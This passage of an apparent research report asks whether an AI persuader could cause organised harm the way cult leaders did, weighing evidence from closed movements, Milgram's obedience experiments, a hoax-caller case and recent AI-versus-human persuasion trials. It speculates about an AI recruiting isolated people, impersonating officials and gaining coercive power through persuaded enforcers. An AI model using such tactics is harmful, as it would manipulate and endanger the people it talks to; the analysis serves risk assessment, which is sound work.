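Most people who attended the Unification Church's introductory workshops did not join, although many parents in the 1970s believed that the church used irresistible mind control and some paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed". *Psychological induction into the large-group* followed people through a 21-day sequence of these workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Only 9% eventually joined, and they had weaker personal ties outside the church than the people who dropped out later in the sequence.

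The workshops offered presence and group activity, yet they persuaded fewer than one in ten of those who came. The share must have been even lower in the general population, because people who agree to attend a religious workshop are already more interested than most.

British evidence is consistent with this. In 1978 and 1979, the sociologist Eileen Barker surveyed 224 British members of the Unification Church, 217 people attending its workshops and 1,621 workshop applicants, according to British Religion in Numbers. She also interviewed people who had nearly joined, according to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984). Barker's *The Unification Church* (2018) puts British membership in the late 1970s and 1980s at a few hundred at most, so the applicants she surveyed outnumbered the country's members several times over. Some applicants may never have attended a workshop, so this comparison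 doesn't give a joining rate.

Converts also left often. Barker explains that the church exaggerated its membership to look successful, while its opponents did so to make it look threatening.

For AI, these figures suggest a low success rate per person, even when a persuader has features that a chatbot lacks. But a persuader that talks to a million people could fail with 99.9% of them and still gain 1,000 followers.

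### Costly displays

Closed movements ask people to believe claims they cannot check, such as that a spacecraft is approaching. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation of how such beliefs spread. People benefit from learning from others, but a speaker can deceive them by professing something he doesn't believe. Henrich argued that learners therefore pay attention to acts that would require a sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief. He called these acts credibility-enhancing displays.

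A villager who says a well is clean gives her neighbours better reason to believe her if she also drinks from it, because she would be risking her health if she were lying. Religious claims can't be tested this directly, but someone who fasts, stays celibate or gives away property for a belief probably holds it sincerely. Sincerity rules out lying as a reason to reject the belief, but it doesn't make the belief true.

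Observers who come to believe after seeing a display may make sacrifices of their own, which then influence other observers. In a related theory, costly acts signal loyalty and help members decide whom to trust. In Henrich's account, the acts also change what observers believe about the world.

Newcomers to the closed movements saw many such acts. The members whom Lofland and Stark observed typically gave their wages to a common fund and their spare time to recruitment, and two women had left their husbands and children. Applewhite and Nettles had given up their former lives, and their followers pooled their money and took new names. This fits Henrich's account but does not confirm it, because people who already believe also make sacrifices, and newcomers may have responded mainly to the warm welcome.

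A chatbot has no health, savings or liberty to put at visible risk. It could claim that it might be shut down for speaking honestly, but users could not check whether the risk was real. If Henrich is right, it should be less persuasive than a person who makes sacrifices for their claims. The disadvantage should be greatest for claims that nobody can check and smaller for practical advice, which a user can try out. Experiments on ritual and on robot preachers test parts of this prediction.

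People other than the persuader may be able to make the visible sacrifices that help others believe a message. The missionary and early converts of the Unification Church made sacrifices for a message that came from a founder in Korea. Members of groups formed around chatbots could do the same for a machine's message. This source of belief is more likely to be missing when a user talks to a chatbot alone and sees nobody make a sacrifice.

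### The argument that coercion came second

A leader needs helpers before he can coerce a large group. Someone has to guard the gate, report the doubters and punish those who try to leave. For a leader who begins with no money, office or weapons, this leads to a simple argument:

1. The leader cannot force his first enforcers to serve him, because he has nobody to do the forcing.
2. He cannot pay them or command them by right, because he has no money or office.
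3. He must therefore persuade them, and any later coercion depends on that persuasion.

If this is correct, subtracting all the harm that involved coercion would underestimate the harm an AI could cause, because an AI that could persuade the first enforcers could gain coercive power through them.

The second premise becomes weaker as a movement grows. Followers' donations can pay for guards who don't have to believe the movement's teachings, although the donations still depend on earlier persuasion. Some people may also volunteer because they enjoy power over others.

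The cases suggest that commitment comes before violence. Jones had led his church for two decades before Jonestown. Moore (1985) recounts in *The Last To Die* that when Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate the settlement, Jones sent followers to kill him. One of them went on what Moore calls a suicide mission, and threats have little effect on someone who already accepts death. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* explains this readiness to die through an "ultimate concern", a goal that matters more to a person than anything else. For the residents of Jonestown, this was preserving their communal solidarity. The killing in Aum Shinrikyo in 1989 also required followers who were already willing to obey.

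The reply is that large-scale organised harm takes more than persuading some people. A few committed enforcers can hold many more people who want to leave. On this view, isolation and force were necessary at the end even if they played no part at the start, and a chatbot would fail at that stage.

Jonestown best supports the reply. *Freedom and Loyalty*, a book chapter on Peoples Temple, reports that Jones generally threatened group suicide in response to defections, as early as 1973. It also describes two defections in 1978, by women in positions of responsibility, as pivotal to the final decision. Departures would have alarmed the leaders less if they had been confident that everyone else wanted to stay. The dead included children, who could not meaningfully consent. *Drinking the Kool-Aid*, from Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, reports that a Guyanese minister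 said some victims showed signs of violence inconsistent with suicide, though this does not establish how many adults resisted.

Aum Shinrikyo is harder to classify. The men who attacked the subway travelled through a large city and could have walked into a police station, so nobody was physically forcing them to go through with it. They may still have been afraid, because the movement had already killed a member who wanted to leave.

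Heaven's Gate shows that a group can carry out a mass suicide without being forced to. The sociologists Balch and Taylor, who studied the group for decades, concluded in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* (2009) that the deaths were "neither prompted by an external threat nor implemented through coercion". Their conclusion is quoted in Salon's *Anatomy of a mass suicide* (2014), an extract from a book by the religion scholar Benjamin Zeller. Several members left after the group began to consider suicide, one of them only weeks before the deaths. Two more believers, who had not been with the group in its final days, took their own lives in 1997 and 1998, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline*.

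Lalich doubts that the members' choices were free. She describes an "illusion of choice" in which the leaders stated their own view and told followers to decide for themselves, although everyone knew which decision would let them stay. In her theory of "bounded choice", rules, peer pressure and an all-embracing belief reinforce one another until members can no longer imagine life outside. Zeller replies that the departures are evidence against such complete dependence. He adds that some former members kept the belief for at least fifteen years after the deaths, without a living leader or the group's daily routine.

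Lalich and Zeller disagree more about how free the members of Heaven's Gate were than about the absence of force. On Lalich's account, social pressure and belief controlled members without guards, which weakens the case that a remote persuader would be harmless. Under the three-part test, social pressure and belief would count as a replacement for force but not for the group, since members lived together and had cut ties with their families.

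Leaders do not always have to isolate people themselves. Most of the converts whom Lofland and Stark studied had few close ties before they met the group, and the people who joined after the American workshops also had weaker ties outside it. A remote persuader could find people who are already isolated or encourage others to withdraw from their friends, but it could not stop those friends from visiting.

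Force may affect how many people take part in the final act more than whether anyone does. Heaven's Gate let doubters leave, and 39 members took part, while Jonestown kept many more people until the end. The two groups also differed in beliefs, membership and the presence of children, so the difference in size is only suggestive. In the adjustment formula, s for coercion is close to zero at recruitment in all three movements. At the final act, it is still close to zero for Heaven's Gate and probably well above zero for Jonestown, though there isn't enough evidence to estimate the Jonestown figure.

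### Cases chosen for their outcome

Choosing cases because they ended in harm can mislead readers about what causes harm, as well as how often it occurs. Many groups have had charismatic leaders, shared homes and strict rules without killing anyone. If those features are almost as common among harmless groups, finding them in Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate is weak evidence about what caused the deaths. These three movements have no matched comparison group, whereas research on Hitler's visits could use the German counties he did not visit.

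Wessinger's book includes two groups that caused concern but did not turn to violence. The Montana Freemen ended a standoff with the FBI in 1996, and Chen Tao survived the failure of its prophecy in 1998. These are useful contrasts, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Wessinger and other scholars advised the FBI during the Freemen standoff, so the way officials handled it may partly explain the peaceful result.

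Studies that began before anyone knew the outcome are less open to hindsight. Lofland and Stark observed conversions as they took place. Balch and Taylor spent two months in Heaven's Gate, posing as recruits and writing notes in bathroom stalls, according to Times Higher Education. Knowledge of the later deaths could not have influenced those notes, but they describe the movement while it was still recruiting in public, not the final decision two decades later.

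Researchers studying the decision to die depend on documents and survivors. The most committed members of Heaven's Gate died, and Zeller acknowledges that the best evidence was lost with them. Former members are more likely to have had doubts, and they know how the group ended. Those who died left written and recorded statements that present their deaths as a free choice, and Zeller treats these statements as evidence about their motives. But a person whose choices had narrowed in the way Lalich describes might have written the same thing.

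Barker (2011) argues that social-science methods provide more reliable information about such movements than most media reports or even personal experience, but converts' memories can still mislead researchers. McKinnon, who re-examined Lofland and Stark's theory, argues that converts reinterpret their own past especially strongly. A convert who now regards his former life as empty may report tensions that he barely noticed at the time. This casts most doubt on the first conditions in the model, which rely on converts' accounts of life before they met the group. The evidence for personal bonds and intensive contact is stronger because the researchers could observe friendships and shared homes directly.

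## Experiments on human influence in person and at a distance

The case studies can't separate the effect of a leader's presence from the effects of everything else in a closed movement. Experimenters can isolate that effect better by keeping the request much the same and varying whether the person making it is in the room. Some have studied orders to hurt a stranger, and others requests for small favours.

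### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone when told to. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes the procedure. A volunteer came to a laboratory at Yale University for what he believed was a study of memory, and took the role of "teacher". An actor in the next room played the "learner". For each wrong answer, the teacher was told to give the learner a stronger electric shock, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The teacher did not know that the shocks were fake.

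In the standard version, the learner mentioned a heart condition beforehand. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, at 270 he screamed, and after 330 he fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, more firmly each time. Teachers who continued to 450 volts counted as obedient.

In Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 participants (65%) obeyed to the end when the experimenter sat a few feet away. When he gave the first instructions in person, then left and gave his orders by telephone, 9 of 40 obeyed (22.5%). *The Obedience Experiments*, a book chapter that lists the conditions in Milgram's book, misprints the second figure as 20.5%.

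Some participants who received their orders by telephone kept pressing the lowest switch while assuring the experimenter that they were raising the voltage. In further sessions, when a participant refused his telephoned orders, the experimenter came back into the room and could often get the participant to continue.

The cheating suggests that the experimenter's absence mattered partly because he could no longer see what the participant was doing. Milgram changed closeness and surveillance together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Someone who gave orders from a distance but could watch through a camera might lose less influence.

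The telephone version was also not fully remote, because the participants had already met the experimenter in his laboratory. He had the authority of a scientist, whereas the founder of a closed movement starts with no official position. Many participants obeyed while protesting, so the result is weak evidence about changed opinions. It is more relevant to organised harm, where some people comply without ever having agreed.

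### How much distance mattered

With 40 people in each condition, the drop of 42.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 62 points. The conditions may also have differed in unintended ways. When different actors played the experimenter and the learner, and the experimenter was still in the room, 20 of 40 people obeyed instead of 26.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reduced this problem by analysing 21 of the conditions together, with 740 participants. Obedience was 33% in the four conditions where the experimenter was absent and 46% in the others. These averages are hard to interpret because several conditions with the experimenter present had other features that weakened obedience, such as companions who refused to go on.

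The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Their coefficient for distance, −1.14, means that the experimenter's absence multiplied the odds of obedience by about 0.32. Applied to the standard version, the calculation is:

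- odds with the experimenter present: 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86
- odds with the experimenter absent: 1.86 × 0.32 = 0.59
- obedience with the experimenter absent: 0.59 ÷ 1.59 = 37%.

On this estimate, obedience falls from 65% to 37%, still a large drop but smaller than in the telephone comparison alone.

One little-known condition, in which the experimenter left recorded instructions, helps to explain why. Although a recording cannot answer objections, 15 of 40 participants obeyed it, six more than obeyed a live voice on the telephone. That difference could easily be chance.

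Explicit orders mattered more than distance. In conditions where nobody told participants to increase the shocks, 12% went to the maximum, compared with 49% in the other conditions. When participants chose the level themselves, only one in 40 reached 450 volts. A remote persuader can still give explicit orders.

Haslam and colleagues also point to weaknesses that reanalysis cannot fix. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script. These problems would bias the estimated effect of distance only if their frequency depended on whether the experimenter was in the room. Nobody measured the participants' belief well enough to tell.

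Dolinski and Grzyb (2024) tested the effect of physical presence within one Polish experiment, which avoided comparing separate studies. They randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements, with the experimenter and the learner each either in the participant's room or elsewhere. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 69 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction when the experimenter was in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere.

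The drop is 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 25. The early stop probably makes the effect look smaller than it would be at higher voltages. In the American experiments the learner first demanded his release at 150 volts, and if the procedure ends there, someone who would have refused at 165 or 300 volts counts as fully obedient.

The learner's location had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Obedience was lower when he was in the same room (57 of 80) than when he was behind a wall (70 of 80). A person who harms someone for a distant persuader is usually near the victim. On this evidence, having the victim close and the authority far away is the arrangement least favourable to obedience.

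### Companions and deputies

In some of the Yale conditions, actors posed as fellow teachers beside the participant. They had a far greater effect when they refused to continue than when they urged the participant on. Without companions, 25 of 40 participants went to the maximum. That number fell to 4 of 40 when two fellow teachers refused, and rose to 29 of 40 when two urged the participant on.

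A closed movement that separates members from doubting friends may therefore gain more from their absence than from the enthusiasm of the believers who replace them. When a person talks to a chatbot alone, no companion is there to object, though friends and relatives can still do so later.

The companions in the laboratory had only just met the participant, and they did not sing, pray or undergo hardship with him. Their influence is therefore evidence about the effect of being in company generally, but not about what a shared ritual adds.

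In another condition the experimenter was called away and put one of the supposed volunteers in charge of choosing the shock levels. With this deputy beside them, 11 of 20 participants obeyed, or 55%. That is much closer to the 65% with the experimenter present than to the 22.5% with the experimenter on the telephone. This gives a value for r, the replacement share in the adjustment formula:

r = (55 − 22.5) ÷ (65 − 22.5) = 0.76

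The deputy restored about three-quarters of the influence lost to distance. This estimate comes from 20 people in a condition that was not designed to measure it, so the true value could be much lower or higher. Still, the deputy had no scientific standing of his own, so an authority may not need to be in the room if someone there gives orders on its behalf.

Obedience also rose when people did only part of the work, as they usually do in organised harm. In one condition, the participant read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end.

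### The police-hoax calls

Between 1994 and 2004 someone posing as a police officer telephoned American fast-food restaurants and persuaded staff to strip-search their colleagues. Judge Acree's Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling in *McDonald's Corporation vs. Ogborn (Louise), et al* (2009) describes one call, in April 2004, in detail.

The caller told an assistant manager that he was investigating a theft, and described a suspect who seemed to match an 18-year-old employee. He said the employee could be searched in the office, or at the police station after an arrest. The manager took the employee's clothes and telephone, then followed the caller's instructions to bring in other people to watch her. A cook said the situation was unacceptable, but he went back to work without doing anything more. The manager's fiancé, who did not work at the restaurant, obeyed the caller for nearly two hours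 and sexually assaulted the employee. The hoax ended after more than three hours, when a maintenance worker and several others recognised it as a fraud.

The caller never entered the building, and nobody there had met him. Even one such case shows that someone can get people to do serious harm without being physically present. It also addresses two limitations of the telephone condition at Yale, where the participants had met the experimenter and the victim was an actor.

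A success rate cannot be calculated from a documented case. Acree records that the caller succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, but does not give the number of failed calls. Thirty successes would be a 50% success rate if he made 60 calls, but only 1% if he made 3,000.

The caller also had the advantages of a human voice and listeners who took him for a police officer. They had reason to think he could have someone arrested, so he used the threat of force though he had none. Expert witnesses in the case attributed the events to a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. A chatbot that presents itself as a chatbot would have none of these advantages, though one that passed itself off as an official might.

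The staff's compliance depended on a false belief about who was calling, lasted a few hours, and did not require them to adopt a cause. The court found that the evidence supported the conclusion that training or a warning would have kept the hoax from succeeding again, and that the company's lawyers had known about the earlier hoaxes. This kind of influence may therefore be easier to stop than a movement's influence over members who know exactly whom they follow.

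The manager's fiancé went to prison for his part in the Kentucky case. The suspected caller was tried and acquitted.

### Requests face to face and by e-mail

Small favours are a much milder outcome, but researchers can study them with hundreds of people. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers at their university to fill in an unpaid questionnaire. Some students asked in person on campus, and the others sent e-mails from their university accounts, with wording as close as possible to the spoken request.

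An average of 7.15 out of 10 people agreed in person, compared with 0.21 out of 10 by e-mail. The researchers report that people were 34 times more likely to agree face to face.

The ratio is correct, but it is easy to misread. The averages and group sizes imply the following totals.

| | People asked | People who agreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 260 | 186 | 71.5% |
| E-mail | 190 | 4 | 2.1% |

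The ratio of 71.5% to 2.1% is 34, but it depends heavily on how few people answered the e-mail. If eight people had answered instead of four, the e-mail rate would be 4.2% and the ratio would be 17. If only two had answered, the ratio would be 68. The difference between the rates stays between 67 and 70 percentage points in all three cases.

The ratio also doesn't carry over to other settings. If a written request already succeeds with 10% of people, asking in person can't be 34 times as effective, because that would require a success rate of 340%.

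The e-mail rate may be very low because recipients could ignore the message, whereas a person approached on campus has to say something. The researchers counted silence as a refusal. The university's ethics board stopped this part of the study early because it was concerned that students were spamming one another, and some recipients probably also saw the message as spam.

A second experiment came closer to comparing people who were paying attention. The researchers offered students $1 to fill in a questionnaire, and asked those who accepted to also correct a document without pay. Face to face, 5.43 out of 7 agreed to the unpaid task, compared with 2.43 out of 7 by e-mail, a ratio of about 2.2.

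All 210 people who received the e-mail had registered beforehand for the paid questionnaire, but only 44 completed it, and the comparison excludes the other 166. To make the two groups the same size, the researchers drew 210 simulated responses from those 44, with repetition, which adds no new information. They report that the raw data led to the same conclusions. The e-mails also came in a batch from a fictitious university address, which may have made them less convincing than a message from a fellow student.

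Despite these flaws, the second experiment is the better guide to chatbots, because a user who has opened a conversation has already given it some attention. The first is more relevant to an AI system that sends unsolicited messages to strangers.

### Why presence helped

Roghanizad and Bohns asked the people who received the requests how they had felt. Those approached in person trusted the requester more, felt more empathy and would have found it more uncomfortable to refuse, with the largest difference in trust.

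A remote persuader can build trust in other ways. The e-mail recipients received a single message from a stranger, while a person who has used the same chatbot for months has a history with it. Discomfort may be harder to replace. Face-to-face requests succeed partly because people want to avoid an awkward refusal, and closing an app is less awkward than turning away from someone who is waiting for an answer.

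Before the first experiment, the students who made the requests expected about 5 people in 10 to agree in person and slightly more by e-mail. They knew that refusing would be easier by e-mail, but did not foresee that their messages would look untrustworthy. Their estimate for e-mail was far too high, so people's impressions of how well written persuasion works are a poor substitute for measurement.

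The same researchers later added telephone and video calls to the comparison. Toronto Metropolitan University summarises two experiments with real requests and two with imagined ones. People expected the channel to make little or no difference, but when they made real requests the differences were large, and asking face to face worked best. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (Catt, 2021) reports that the researchers recommend video or telephone calls over e-mail or text for people who have to ask from a distance.

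A voice, with or without a face, seems to restore some of the influence lost in text, but not all of it. We would expect this if social presence explained part of the advantage of meeting in person and being in the same place explained the rest. The callers in these experiments were people, so we can't tell from them whether a synthetic voice has the same effect.

Gerber and Green (2000) ran a field experiment on canvassing, telephone calls and direct mail as ways of raising voter turnout. Roghanizad and Bohns cite it among the earlier evidence that requests are far more effective face to face. Turnout, like completing a questionnaire, is a single act. A canvasser's request can get someone to the polls without changing their opinion of the candidates.

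### The outcome that depends most on presence

The table converts the main comparisons into values of s, from the adjustment formula. Here, s is the proportion by which compliance fell when the person giving the order or making the request was not physically present.

| Comparison | In person | At a distance | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, orders by telephone | 65% | 22.5% | 0.65 |
| Haslam and colleagues, adjusted estimate | 65% | 37% | 0.43 |
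| Dolinski and Grzyb, stopped at 150 volts | 86% | 74% | 0.14 |
| Roghanizad and Bohns, first e-mail experiment | 71.5% | 2.1% | 0.97 |
| Roghanizad and Bohns, second e-mail experiment | 78% | 35% | 0.55 |

A single act of commitment depends on presence more than the other three outcomes do, at least when a stranger asks for it in writing. Much of the loss occurs because people ignore the request, but s is still above one half among those who answered. These values may not hold for larger sacrifices, because the acts studied were small, and someone who corrects a document to avoid an awkward moment might not hand over savings for the same reason.

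Changing people's opinions appears to depend much less on physical presence. Radio speakers changed large numbers of votes without meeting their listeners, and Hitler's personal appearances usually added almost nothing to his party's campaign.

The evidence on organised harm is mixed. Distance weakened obedience in both the American and the Polish experiments, by amounts that differ too much to average. But the hoax caller needed only a few compliant people in each restaurant, and the deputy at Yale restored most of the obedience lost when the experimenter was absent. It may be important for someone to be present at the scene of the harm, even if that person is not the persuader.

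We can learn least from these experiments about lasting commitment, because they tested a single order or request. The best evidence on it still comes from the closed movements. If intensive contact with members matters as much in general as it seemed to in those movements, lasting commitment could depend on presence even more than small favours do, and more on the presence of fellow believers than on the leader's.

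## Experiments that compare machines with human persuaders in text, voice and body

The experiments on human requests measured how much influence a person lost by not being in the room. Most experiments with AI instead compare a human and a machine that communicate with the listener in the same way, usually through a chat window. These experiments can show which of them persuades better in writing, but not how much more persuasive the human would have been in person.

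### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The revised paper's title limits the claim to text.

Three of the experiments concerned opinions. Each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The platform chose between human and AI at random, and the researchers did not tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

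The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to professionals. Some had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. All but the ordinary survey workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

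| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

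The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

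The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, they chatted with one of 18 human canvassers or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much.

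The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research, so the result reflects the strategy as well as the model. The sums were also small, since people were giving away part of an unexpected £1. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 people, or about £36.50 each, and the result may not hold for donations of that size from people's own money.

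An AI that changes people's opinions may not change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both effects and found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing this earlier work, note that effects on opinions and actions can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations, which work best on opinions, are less effective at getting people to take political action.

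In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted their participants again. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A single short conversation with an AI or a human did not produce anything like lasting commitment, but nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuader every day for months, as members of closed movements did.

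### How speed and length produced the lead

The human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

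The restricted models also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants largely could not tell when a partner got facts wrong, so false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones.

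This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not randomly assign the number of claims. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

Once the humans and the AI wrote at the same length and speed, neither had a measurable advantage in persuading people who didn't know which they were talking to. In terms of the three-part test, the amount of information an AI can supply may make up for what it lacks, at least when the aim is to change an opinion.

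### What canvassers lose in a chat window

A canvasser on a doorstep can watch the listener's face and change approach. The canvasser also benefits because people are more trusting and feel more awkward refusing in person, as Roghanizad and Bohns found for face-to-face requests. Canvassers lose these advantages when they move to a chat window, whereas a chatbot loses nothing because it had no physical presence.

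The chat window also slows people down. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, whereas people normally speak at well over 100. The platform blocked pasting and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. In a spoken conversation, humans would recover most of this speed, while the AI would have to slow down because a listener can follow only so many words a minute. If speed and length explain the AI's lead in text, the lead should shrink in speech.

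The canvassers added 6.6 pence in text, compared with the AI's 21.3 pence. By the adjustment formula, which is only rough, they would match the AI in person if s, the share of their usual effect that depends on presence, were 0.69, because 6.6 ÷ (1 − 0.69) is about 21.3. Roghanizad and Bohns's second e-mail experiment gave an s of 0.55, which would bring the canvassers to about 15 pence, still behind the AI. Their first gave 0.97, which would put the canvassers far ahead.

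Either side could therefore do better on the doorstep. The values of s come from students asking for small favours, and the canvassers' figure of 6.6 pence has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Presence probably matters less when the aim is to change an opinion, as the radio studies suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive.

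They also acknowledge that the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. This limits the comparison with leaders of closed movements, whose committed followers had often known them for years.

### Why an earlier meta-analysis found no difference

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of 12 comparisons between language models and humans, with 17,422 participants, into one estimate. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09 (measured as Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for sample size). They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show an overall difference.

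About 76% of the variation between the studies' results was beyond what chance would produce, so the near-zero average tells us little about any particular model or setting. The meta-analysis also differs from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in three ways.

- Date. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues began their first experiment that October.
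- Model. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later experiments used models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.
- Format. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply.

Format matters because conversation is more persuasive than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A fixed message also removes the AI's speed advantage, because the human author writes it beforehand.

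Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. With the other factors held constant, AI did much worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. But the analysis included only 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

Two papers with overlapping authors are more helpful, because they tested the same policy with older and newer models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) supplied nearly half of the meta-analysis's participants. It compared a text chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage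 points, and their effects still did not detectably differ five weeks later. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no measurable difference.

A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one of the two measures.

The result changed with the next models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots in August 2025 on the same tuition policy. On average, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Even the weakest, xAI's Grok 4, did better than the video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a human advertisement. A technical fault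 had left the advertisement blank, so the 5.9-point figure comes from the 2025 paper, adjusted for differences between the participants.

The human videos had about the same effect on the tuition question in both papers, while the chatbots' effect grew by roughly half. Better models may explain the increase, but the instructions also changed. In 2025 the researchers told the chatbot to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, and it typically wrote about 260 words per conversation. In the later experiment, they told the chatbots either simply to persuade or to use information, and the chatbots typically wrote 614 words.

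The increase in length fits the explanation from the debater experiments. But instructing the models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, and the other three models stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Chen, Kalla and Le ran another experiment in November 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5. The older chatbots had already beaten the videos, so they thought a human comparison was unnecessary and didn't include one.

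In both papers, the people in the videos had faces and voices but could not answer questions, while the chatbots could answer but used only text. The chatbots still did at least as well as the videos, so being able to respond can make up for the lack of a visible speaker. These comparisons don't show how the chatbots would have done against the same people in live conversation.

For current models in conversation, the later experiments are better evidence than the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis is still a useful guide to short written messages, where the AI has less opportunity to overwhelm the reader with information.

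### AI voices on the telephone

A phone call allows a fairer comparison than a text chat because the machine has a voice and the human doesn't have to type. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or female voice.

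The gender of the voice made no overall difference, but female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflicted with stereotypes about women. Listeners apparently applied some of their expectations about people to synthetic voices.

The experiment compared one AI voice with another, so it can't show whether a human caller would have done better or whether the same agents would have done worse in text. It also doesn't show how much it matters whether listeners know they are talking to a machine.

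*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) provides limited evidence from a test in which people spoke with an AI and could read a live transcript. The AI changed their views more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in the audio version, and there was no human persuader.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human debt collectors who called borrowers after a missed payment. The AI callers were substantially less effective at getting people to pay. The evidence comes from a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off.

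When humans took over six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom humans had called throughout. They were also more likely to miss later payments. An ineffective first caller may therefore reduce repayment in a way that a better caller can't fully reverse.

This study measured real payments, but it tested older AI. The paper is from March 2025 and follows borrowers for a year, so the first calls took place in early 2024 at the latest, long before the models that beat the debaters. AI may also be poorly suited to debt collection. Borrowers already know they owe the money, so thirty more facts are unlikely to change their minds.

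By contrast, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports that AI callers did about as well as human ones in a survey experiment where 4,100 American adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. Participants' compliance depended most on how persuasive the caller was, regardless of whether they thought it was a human or an AI.

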